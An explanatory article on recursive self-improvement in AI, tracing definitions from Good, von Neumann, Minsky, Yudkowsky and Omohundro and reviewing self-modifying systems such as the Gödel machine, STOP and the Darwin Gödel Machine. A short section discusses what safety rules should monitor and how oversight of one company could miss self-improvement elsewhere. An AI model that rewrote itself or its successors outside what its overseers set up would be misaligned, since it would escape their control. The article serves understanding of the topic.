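# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it was first defined to mean, and why the "self" is usually AI systems in general

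## What is recursive self-improvement, in outline?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, and each improvement increases the ability to make further ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the name for a program that rewrites itself. According to Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the idea stayed theoretical for decades, until AI systems recently became good enough at programming, mathematics and research for companies to start pursuing it.

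Conitzer describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which creates a better one still, and so on. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, describe the same loop at the scale of a whole field. AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI speeds up the research again. Both descriptions leave open what improves, although the word "self" seems to settle it. Understanding why this is a real question requires a rough idea of how companies build AI systems.

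### The parts of an AI system

The core of a present-day AI system is a model, a neural network made of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the network processes a very large number of examples, and whenever it makes mistakes, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights so that it does better (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find out what people mean by "model". They found the usage muddled, and proposed that a model consists of its trained parameters (here, the weights) and its architecture, the plan by which the units connect.

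A training run is one such process from start to finish. Its first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a stage of refinement follows. The computing power used is called compute, and companies also need it to run finished models and test new ideas. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

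When the training run ends, the model's weights are saved in a file, and ordinary use, such as answering questions, does not change them. Developers often resume training later, but that is a deliberate step that produces a new version of the model.

A model's weights can also be copied. An instance is one running copy of a model, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run thousands of instances at once, each working on its own task. Genewein and colleagues count this among the main differences between digital and human intelligence, since nobody can duplicate an experienced engineer overnight.

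On its own, a model takes in text or other data and produces more of it. To do a job, it needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around it. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, lists typical parts of a scaffold: the instructions that precede every request, the code that passes the model's requests to tools, and the code that extracts the answer from the model's output. Many scaffolds also keep notes from earlier work and run a control loop, which checks a result and decides whether the model should try again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that can plan and carry out a task of many steps with little or no human oversight. The model and everything around it make up the system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat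 window, web access and other components.

A successor is a new model that replaces the one that helped build it. It usually comes from a separate training run and has its own weights.

### Getting better, and getting better at improving

Many machines improve themselves in an ordinary sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, uses the example of a robot that learns to grasp to distinguish the learner from the improver, the process that changes the learner. Suppose the robot drops a cup, a training procedure adjusts its movements, and it drops fewer cups from then on. Its grasping has improved, but the training procedure hasn't changed, so the next round of training will work no better than the last. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the system also revises the training procedure, keeps the revised version and uses it for later learning.

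The two are easy to confuse, because in both cases an observer sees a robot that drops fewer cups. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore separates three questions: whether the system acts better, whether the new procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver improves itself. Each can be true without the next being true. The proposed test for the third requires the new improver to do better than its parent on failures that neither has learned from, which rules out a revision that changes nothing or only memorises old repairs.

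Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, puts the distinction into a form that one could in principle measure. Write W₁ for the least work that a first system needs to make an improvement of some given size, and W₂ for the least work that its successor needs to make a comparable further improvement. There is recursive gain if the first system helped to produce the second and

W₂ < W₁,

or if the second can make a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement, by this criterion, requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. The words "comparable further" matter. A stronger system will of course reach an old target more easily, but that does not show that the next step up has become easier. If the work per step falls from 100 days to 80 and then to 64, the systems are getting better at improving. If it climbs from 100 to 110 to 125 while test scores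 keep rising, the systems are getting better and, by Sunehag's criterion, that is all they are doing.

Some descriptions build more into the term. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, contrasts a linear run of ordinary improvements with a recursive run in which each step yields "exponentially more" than the one before. The distinction doesn't require exponential growth, since a process can be recursive even if it eventually peters out. The work needed for each improvement might fall by less and less each time, and Sunehag points out that it cannot fall forever. If work is counted in whole steps and the size of the improvement stays fixed, a process whose first improvement takes W₁ steps can reduce that work at most W₁ − 1 times.

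### Three generations of one company's models

A hypothetical company has just finished training a model, M1. It starts 10,000 instances of M1, each in a scaffold that lets it write programs and use part of the company's compute. Some write the software for the next training run. Others test ideas on small models and discard most of the ideas. A third group writes practice problems for the next model and checks the answers. Human researchers read the results, choose among them and approve the final design. The company then trains the next model, M2.

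M2 is a new file of weights. The company shuts down the instances of M1 and starts 10,000 instances of M2 in the same scaffold. These instances help build M3, which then replaces M2.

Whether the improvement is recursive depends on how good M2 is at this job. Suppose the instances of M1 took 100 days to make an improvement of a certain size, and the instances of M2 make a comparable further improvement in 80 days with the same compute and human help. The step from M1 to M2 then shows recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, and if M3 does better again, the gain has continued. If M2 instead writes better letters and gives better medical advice, but its instances still need 100 days, the company has a better product without recursive gain.

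Even when the gain is real, it is unclear what improved "itself". M1's weights were the same on the day the company retired it as on the day its training ended, and none of its 10,000 instances became more capable through the work they did. M2 may have learned partly from material that M1 produced, but it is a different file of weights.

One possible answer is that nothing did. M1 made something better than M1, and M2 made something better than M2, in the way that a teacher may train a pupil who surpasses her without becoming a better teacher. This is the answer on the single-system reading, the view that the "self" is one AI program that changes its own workings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* words its definition along these lines, as an AI system that improves "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code" and then uses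 the improved version to improve further. (The word "version" leaves some room. Someone might call M2 a version of M1, although the two share no weights.)

Another answer is that the company's line of models improved itself, much as a car maker's range improves while every car already on the road stays as it was. Here M1, M2 and M3 are stages of one continuing thing. Sunehag's criterion fits this answer because it applies to a chain of states, each of which helps to produce the next. Elon Musk similarly said of his company xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it". The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports this remark, along with his proviso that the process was not yet fully automated.

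The broadest answer is that AI in general improved itself. Suppose that M2 also learned from programs written by another company's model, and that it was trained on chips a third firm had designed with the help of AI. Then the M-models did not improve on their own, and it is hard to say which system is the "self". The collective reading avoids this problem because it takes the "self" to be AI systems in general, so a system that builds a better successor counts, whoever owns either of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, without any single AI rewriting itself. Genewein and colleagues call the "self" "purely structural", meaning only that the process feeds back into itself.

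The collective reading includes the company's line of models as a special case, so the main disagreement is over whether building a successor counts as self-improvement. Usage has not settled this. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects dated quotations from 1965 to 2026 on this and related ideas. They describe both systems that change themselves and systems that design their successors.

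Whether a system has improved itself can depend on what counts as part of it. While M1 was in service, its instances may have left notes and small tools in the scaffold that helped later instances of M1 work faster. M1's weights didn't change in that time, but if "the system" includes the scaffold as well as the weights, even the single-system reading might count this as a little self-improvement. Sunehag deals with this by fixing the system's boundary before making any comparison and keeping it fixed.

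### What depends on the answer

The choice of reading determines which systems count as recursively self-improving. On the single-system reading, the invented company could give M1 every job in its laboratory and still not have recursive self-improvement if the resulting model was separate from M1. On the collective reading, a weak form may have been under way for some time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops of this kind are "arguably already at play".

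People also disagree about how much humans can do before the process stops counting as recursive self-improvement, a separate question that often gets mixed up with what the "self" is. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined a working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon found that its members had to be clearer about what they meant by the term. It was unclear whether it still applied if people carried out some of the steps, or if the AI did all the work and people only supplied more hardware or approved proposals. AI companies differ on this as well. The answer doesn't settle what the "self" is, since a laboratory with no human staff could build one successor after another without any model changing its own weights, while a single program that rewrites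 itself might need a person's permission for every edit.

The reading also affects how fast one should expect the process to go, because it changes the generation time, meaning the time from one improved system to the next. To use invented figures, ten generations would take five years if each needed a full training run and half a year passed between models, but ten days if a program could rewrite and test itself in a day. The real contrast is less clear. A program whose abilities lie in its weights needs time for some kind of training to change them, and a company can improve its scaffold between training runs. Still, someone who pictures a program editing itself and someone who pictures a series of training runs are likely to expect very different speeds, even if they agree about how capable the AI is.

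What a safety rule should monitor also depends on where the danger lies. If it lies in one program that changes itself, the natural thing to monitor is whether a running system can alter its own weights or code, but in the example this would never detect anything. If it lies in a line of models, the things to monitor are the training runs and the share of the research that AI does. If it lies in AI in general, even close monitoring of one company may miss improvements made elsewhere.

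Boundaries like this already cause trouble in law. Sun and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems without clearly distinguishing the two. They also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model, because the parts they had built around the model had led it to produce the material. A rule on self-improvement would need a similar decision about what it covers. If it only required a company to report changes to a model already in use, it would not cover the months in which M1 was helping to build M2.

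## What did the first definitions say?

The idea of AI that improves AI and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" come from different people. In 1965 Good described a machine that designs other machines. Yudkowsky, who was using the phrase by 2002, meant a program that rewrites itself. The hope behind both is older. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, says computer scientists have dreamed of software that can improve itself since their field began. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, mentions Alan Turing's proposal for a "child machine" that people would teach like a child until it reached adult intelligence. He also mentions the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early meeting on AI for which self-improvement was a proposed topic. According to Hall, attempts to build a system that could keep improving itself had failed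 consistently for half a century, and the belief that one could succeed had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

### Good's machine that designs machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines, he pointed out, is one of these activities, so such a machine could produce "even better machines". The result, Good wrote, would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. (He added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.)

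If a machine beats every human at every intellectual activity, and machine design is one of those activities, then it beats every human at machine design. Good's claim that it could design "even better machines" needs another step, since he presumably meant machines better than the ultraintelligent one. The natural argument is that people built the first ultraintelligent machine, so something that designs machines better than they do should be able to improve on it. But Good compared his machine with one person at a time, and the first ultraintelligent machine would almost certainly be the work of many people over many years. A machine could outdo each of them and still fall short of what they achieved together, although many copies of it might not.

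The explosion needs a further premise, that each new machine is better at designing machines by enough to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers made this premise explicit in 2010. Cunningham quotes his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good's premises allow for this, so his "unquestionably" is too strong.

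Good's argument doesn't require a machine to change itself. He defined his machine by what it can do, so it could work in any way, and it need not understand its own workings or be able to edit them. In the example of the hypothetical company, M1 would qualify if it were clever enough, even though its weights don't change after training. A program that redesigned itself would also qualify, because it would be designing a machine. But the wording most naturally describes a machine that builds successors, since it designs "machines", in the plural, and the explosion comes from what it makes.

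Good thought that the people who build the first such machine would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Most of the paper is about this problem, with long sections on recall, meaning and "cell assemblies", groups of brain cells that work together. According to the paper's contents list, ultraintelligent machines and their value take up about four of its 58 pages. The idea is a few years older than its usual date. The paper grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

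### Von Neumann and Minsky

In 1966, a year after Good's paper appeared, two other well-known texts came out that described machine improvement in quite different ways.

One early account was John von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another at least as complicated as itself. Factory machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have produced more complicated descendants. He proposed an automaton that builds whatever a written description specifies, then copies the description into the new machine. If the description is of the automaton itself, the automaton reproduces. If the description is altered, the offspring will differ from the parent and may be more complicated. Von Neumann believed that automata below a critical level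 of complexity could produce only simpler ones, while those above it could produce others more complex and more capable than themselves.

Von Neumann's theory, like Good's, is about machines that build successors, and no automaton in it has to alter its own workings. But it is much less about intelligence. Good's machine builds a better machine because it is good at design, whereas a change to the description of von Neumann's automaton could be an accident, which selection then keeps or discards, as in evolution.

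Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the other case in *Scientific American*, in which a single machine improves itself. He expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once people had programs with a real capacity for self-improvement. The machine would improve both itself and its model of itself, meaning its picture of its own workings. Both readings of the "self" were in print by 1966, decades before Yudkowsky wrote about recursive self-improvement.

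### A program that understands itself

Yudkowsky was writing about "seed AI" by 2001, and his *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defined it as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The definition leaves "recursive self-improvement" unexplained, so readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding discussion.

In that discussion Yudkowsky separated an improver from the material it works on. He called a process weakly self-improving if improvements to the material make further improvements easier while the improver stays roughly constant. Human culture is one example. It grows quickly because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but the brains that do the work have hardly changed. Evolution acting on the ancestors of humans was another example. In a strongly self-improving process, better material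 also makes the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because the material it works on includes its own program.

Yudkowsky also described how this would begin. Once the AI rewrites one of its components, that component is partly the AI's work and partly its programmers'. Anything that then makes the AI cleverer gives it a chance to rewrite the component again and do it better. This second rewrite may or may not lead to a third. He compared this to a row of dominoes, where the effect of tipping one depends on how the others stand.

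Human programmers play a large part in Yudkowsky's account. At first the AI is no more useful to them than an optimising compiler, an ordinary tool that translates a program into machine code and makes it run faster. Then it can improve a handful of its own components. Later it takes over a significant share of the work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the last listed stage, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvements, but the programmers are better at it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the list left out the obvious next stages, in which the AI catches up with the programmers and overtakes them, and remarked that AI researchers generally treated that subject as taboo. He thus thought an AI could start to improve itself while people were still involved, and he expected them to dominate the early stages. He also warned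 against treating recursive self-improvement as "a cheap way to achieve AI".

The AI he had in mind was very unlike today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks. Its programmers would design its parts on purpose, and it would come to understand what each part was for. According to a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and AI, self-improvement would be harder for systems not designed with it in mind, such as neural networks.

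The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made self-understanding even more central. In a September 2007 talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, he described a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve (Omohundro, 2007). A longer and far more demanding definition from his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), requires the system to have an internal description of its own program, programming language, hardware and the logic it reasons with. The system also writes code, watches itself run that code, learns from what it sees, and can change every aspect of itself.

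If M1 helped train M2 by trial and error, without understanding how either works, it would fail this test but could still pass Good's, which requires only better designs. Even so, Omohundro too pictured a series of versions, since he asked whether such systems would behave as intended after "many generations of self-improvement". He believed self-improvement would push them all towards the same architecture, which he derived from von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

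### The levels argument

Yudkowsky explained the term much more fully in a blog post, "Recursive Self-Improvement", dated 1 December 2008. He wrote it during a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and it appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In the post, he sorted the work behind any solved problem into levels and admitted that the boundaries between them were partly arbitrary.

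When engineers build a bridge, the bridge is the object level, the particular problem that someone wants to solve. The engineers use knowledge, such as how gravity works, and metaknowledge, which is knowledge about how to find things out. Science is the main example of metaknowledge. All of this depends on the cognitive level, the brain circuitry that does the thinking. People tend to overlook this level because they cannot observe it in themselves. As Yudkowsky put it, you know what you are seeing, but you don't know how your visual cortex works. The metacognitive level is whatever built the circuitry, which was natural selection in humans and is, at least at first, the programmers in an AI.

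Human progress has changed the lower levels enormously but not the top ones. As Yudkowsky wrote, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." Someone who learns calculus can solve problems that defeated earlier generations, but does so with the same kind of brain.

He then imagined asking a very capable AI to write a program that plays chess. The AI would use its knowledge and its cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which it thinks, to produce the program, but would itself work just as it did before. Next he imagined asking it for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. The AI would approach this like any other object-level problem. But if it stores its own memories with X and finds a better algorithm, it can replace X in its own code. It will then work on every later problem, including the next improvement to itself, with a better memory.

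Yudkowsky described this as the metacognitive level collapsing into the object level, meaning that the AI's problems now include designing its own mind, which used to be someone else's job. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a program that would do this, the Gödel machine, and Yudkowsky agreed that it involved this kind of recursion.

### Why he expected it to stall or explode

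To show what feedback does to growth, Yudkowsky used a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest will have received $30 after three years and $300 after thirty. The total follows

y = mt,

where t is the time in years and m is the yearly payment. An owner who puts every payment into more bonds has a larger sum earning interest each year, so the growth depends on what has already accumulated:

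dy/dt = my,

where m is now the rate of interest. The solution is exponential. If the original bond cost $100 and pays 10% a year, reinvesting the interest for thirty years brings in about $1,645 instead of $300. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these. He used them to explain why he didn't expect past trends to continue, since the future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not.

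His forecast was that the loop would either die out quickly or run away. An image he took from nuclear physics helps to explain why he saw so little room in between. In a chain reaction, each neutron leads to the release of others. If it leads to 0.9994 others on average the reaction fades, and if it leads to 1.0006 the reaction grows. Call this number k, and read it loosely as the number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible. A single improvement then produces

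1 + k + k² + k³ + …

improvements in total, counting itself. If k is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and about 1,667 when k is 0.9994. Once k reaches 1 there is no limit. A small change in k can therefore make an enormous difference to the result.

Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that soon stopped. A compiler that optimises its own code will run faster, perhaps by half, but it still makes the same improvements as before, so a second pass gains nothing. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could revise its own rules of thumb, including some of the rules it used for revising rules. It improved noticeably, made a few more changes and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought a young AI would stall in the same way, and that its programmers would have to help it improve until its own improvements were large enough to set off others.

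He had no example of an AI running away, so he argued from history. With natural selection working at a roughly constant rate, brains had improved steadily or a little faster than steadily. There was no sign that later steps took much longer than earlier ones. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Better brains also did not need vastly more hardware, since the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. With brains then roughly constant, human technology had grown exponentially or faster. He argued that if the results of such a process are fed back into the thing that drives it, growth at a pace humans would find normal is very unlikely, because it would take "exactly the right law of diminishing returns". He expected that at some point AI would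 rise far beyond human ability within weeks or hours.

This is the weakest part of the post. The evidence from evolution concerns a blind search, and Yudkowsky conceded that a search with insight might run into diminishing returns where evolution had not. k could also start above 1 and fall below it as easy improvements run out, which would give a spurt of growth and then a plateau. The calculation with k also leaves out time. At k = 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles after about 1,155 rounds. That is a little over three years if a round takes a day, and nearly 580 years if it takes six months. A forecast of weeks or hours therefore requires a k well above 1, very short rounds or both, and short rounds are easier to imagine for a program that edits itself than for a company that trains successors.

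### Could Yudkowsky's "self" include a new AI?

Taken literally, the 2008 definition leaves out M2, because M1 doesn't rewrite its own source code or cognitive algorithms. Yudkowsky defended having a term "so narrow as to refer to an AI rewriting its own source code", and a day later he described recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms.

But the people he was arguing against had said that humanity was already improving itself, and so was already in an intelligence explosion. He answered that inventing agriculture, which lets a society support more inventors, is different from rewriting one's own code. Neither side was discussing an AI that builds a successor.

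His levels partly fit a series of systems in which each designs the next. In the chess example, he said that the AI's metacognitive level was the object-level work of the programmer who wrote it. By the same rule, M2's metacognitive level is partly the object-level work of M1. AI is then designing the minds of AI, but M1 designs M2's mind and M2 designs M3's. No system designs its own mind, so the levels meet across generations instead of inside one program.

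Some of his other examples are closer to Good's picture. In the same post he recalled a question he had asked in 1996: if computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers are doing the research? By 2008 he found this "horrifyingly naive", but he kept it as an illustration of the feedback loop. The next day he wrote that it would be odd if computing power kept growing at the same exponential rate once "the improving computers" were doing the research. A few days later he imagined chip engineers who run on the chips they design. In these examples computers improve computers, and no machine has to edit its own program. He also said the process would lead to what Good had called an intelligence explosion. Around 2006 he had cited Good's paper in support of recursive self-improvement, although Good's machine designs other machines.

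Yudkowsky also drew the boundary of a single AI less firmly than his 2008 wording suggests. In 2002 he had speculated that the hard line between a group and an individual might be peculiar to humans, since AIs could share thoughts, memories and skills directly. By 2013, in a passage that Cunningham quotes, he was writing about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", where mental work produces "larger brains, faster brains, or better mind designs", the last of which can be used in a new mind as well as an existing one.

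Yudkowsky did define recursive self-improvement as self-rewriting. But these texts don't show that he considered successors and ruled them out, and several of his examples come close to including them.

### Where the phrase came from

It is uncertain who first used the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham credits it to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and dates it to 2007, when the text appeared as a book chapter. That date is too late, because the 2002 manuscript already contains the sentence about seed AI. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a 2006 mailing list message, Yudkowsky confirmed that he had written the text in 2002 and said that many of his opinions had changed since. Someone else may have used the phrase earlier, since "recursive" and "self-improvement" were both ordinary terms in computing. A 2026 paper by Cunningham and co-authors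 calls Yudkowsky only the plausible origin of the phrase.

Recursive self-improvement therefore has two original meanings. The idea goes back at least to Good, whose machines build successors, and the term probably goes back to Yudkowsky, whose program rewrites itself. Anyone who appeals to "the original meaning" has to say which one they mean. Later writers did not always keep the two apart. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an early version of an AI "could design an improved version of itself", and he called the repetition of this step recursive self-improvement. He combined the term Yudkowsky used with Good's idea of machines designing machines, and "version of itself" could describe either a successor or a rewritten program.

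## Can a single AI program improve itself?

In theory, it can. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides when to rewrite. The design has stayed theoretical. The systems people now call self-improving work by trial and error, and many change only the software around a model.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a computer running a program with two parts. One part, the problem solver, interacts with the outside world and may do so badly at first. The other, the proof searcher, looks for changes to the program that it can prove are improvements. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

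Before the machine starts, its designers give it a goal and a set of axioms, which are statements it treats as true without proof. The goal is a utility function, u, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The axioms describe what each hardware instruction does and what resources it uses, how the environment may respond to the machine's actions, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the machine's own initial code. A program can contain a complete description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

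The proof searcher tries out many short programs, which write candidate replacements for the current software and proofs about them. Every line of a proof has to be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has observed about its own memory. The searcher then checks whether the last line is what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. In simplified notation, this says

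u(switch now) > u(keep searching).

If it does, control passes to the replacement, which may rewrite all the software, proof searcher included. Otherwise the search goes on.

Suppose the candidate would double the speed of one routine in the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove that the time saved over the rest of its life is worth more than the time needed to make the change. It doesn't have to calculate how much reward it will collect with or without the change. After the change, it uses the faster searcher to look for further rewrites, so it has also become better at improving itself. Because the same program makes and receives the improvement, this is the purest form of the single-system reading and an example of the collapse of levels that Yudkowsky later described.

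### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has a higher expected reward than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. For example, a rewrite might add 10 units of reward but rule out a later one that would add 25, even after subtracting the reward lost by waiting. Continuing to search has the higher expected reward because it might find the later rewrite, so a machine with correct axioms cannot prove that switching now is better. It will therefore not take a small gain that rules out a larger one its own search could be expected to find.

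The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and these may include the statement that a certain rewrite would help. The machine has to ignore such rewrites. Schmidhuber acknowledged that for some environments and utility functions it would never prove a target theorem, and so would never change its original code.

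The theorem also does not guarantee that the rewrites are good for anyone. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, but not that they are true. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite would increase its utility. People also write the utility function, and they may specify the wrong goal.

Then there is the time that the search takes. Schmidhuber showed that if some short program w finds proofs of difficulty k in f(k) steps, his initial searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f(k). But the constant is roughly 1/P(w), where P(w) is the share of the search time that w receives. If w has 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 possible ones, its share is

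P(w) = 10⁻²⁰,

and the multiplier is 10²⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need more than 3,000 years for 10²⁰ steps. The machine might speed up its searcher before then, but it would first have to find the proof that allows it to.

For present-day AI, obtaining the proofs is an even greater obstacle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new testing tool. Even a tool that seems useful may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup. Whether the tool helps depends on how training has shaped the model, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. The practical alternative is to add the tool and see whether the agent performs better.

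### A scaffold that rewrites itself

An early experiment of this kind with a modern language model was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can work on itself. Writing Iₜ for the improver after t rounds, û for the scoring method and L for the language model,

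Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The score û is the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces for some other set of tasks. In the main experiment, the task was to predict the labels of ten-digit binary strings, where each label depends on a hidden subset of the digits and a few labels are wrong. Averaged over five runs, scores on new instances rose over the first three rounds.

An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five tasks it had not been tried on before. It scored 75.1% on one kind of logic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the original, but gained only 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. The loop depended heavily on the quality of the underlying model, which it could not change.

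In STOP, only the scaffold changed, and Zelikman and colleagues chose the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds. They wrote that it was "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model stayed the same. Still, the improver did get better at its job of improving programs. It is less clear whether it also got better at improving improvers, since the researchers warned that skill at the tasks does not necessarily bring skill at self-improvement. Rising scores can't show whether it did, because an improver that never changed might also have raised them through repeated attempts.

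### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested that possibility directly with the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a program picks an agent as a parent. A new feature is proposed based on records of the tasks the parent failed, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The new agent then takes a coding test and, if it can still edit code, joins an archive of all the working agents so far.

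After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks used from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in existing software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so some of the apparent gain was probably luck or a close fit to those 50 tasks. But much of the gain was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that run had not used. When the researchers replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model.

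The improvements were the kind a programmer might make. Agents gained a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and they began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which the first agent made every modification, so that the agents could improve but the improver could not. Its scores rose early on and soon levelled off, while the full system continued to improve. This is better evidence of a growing ability to make improvements than anything in the STOP results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) proposes a scheme for checking claims of recursive self-improvement that requires this kind of comparison, with the same budget for both versions. Apart from this comparison, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reasonably assumed that agents with higher coding scores were also better at modifying themselves,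 because self-modification is a coding task.

The archive makes it hard to say which program improved itself. A run produces a family tree of agents, and the best one is at the end of a single branch. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them. The researchers also tried a version without an archive, which always modified its latest working agent. This was the closest of their designs to one program rewriting itself, and it did worse than the full system because a bad change made every later improvement harder.

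So the system that worked best was a population. People had written its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change them. The researchers had also set the benchmarks. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, goes further towards treating the family of agents as the unit. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its search follows a measure of how productive whole branches of the tree are. Other designs make more of the machinery editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

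A frozen model limits a system even if the system can rewrite its entire scaffold. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports 13 rounds of scaffold changes around a model with 4 billion parameters. The score on 48 development tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.204 in the first round but only from 0.221 to 0.225 in the third, and in three later rounds a judge rejected both proposed changes. Some later changes did help, particularly new tools. The practical question, as the paper's subtitle indicates, is when to stop rewriting the scaffold and start training the weights.

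### Agents that train a model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system of the same name that does change weights. The researchers used it for post-training, the refinement stage of a training run, on a 30-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model. The test was a public competition on logical puzzles.

In each of four rounds, eight identical coding agents worked separately for days or weeks. Seven tried different changes to the training data or the training recipe, which includes settings such as how fast the weights change, and one reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance. An overseeing agent then read the results and rewrote the search policy, a document listing what the next round's agents should try. No person intervened between the preparation of the starting materials and the final entry. The system's score on the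 competition's leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which put it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries at the beginning of June 2026. The best human entry scored 0.87.

Data, recipe and weights all changed, but the improvements to the weights did not build on one another, because every agent in every round began from the same human-built starting point rather than from an earlier winner. Shi and colleagues had tried letting specialised agents build on each other's unfinished work, but errors accumulated until the researchers could no longer tell which changes had helped. The final design also did not have a newly trained model train the next one. The search policy was the main thing that carried over from round to round.

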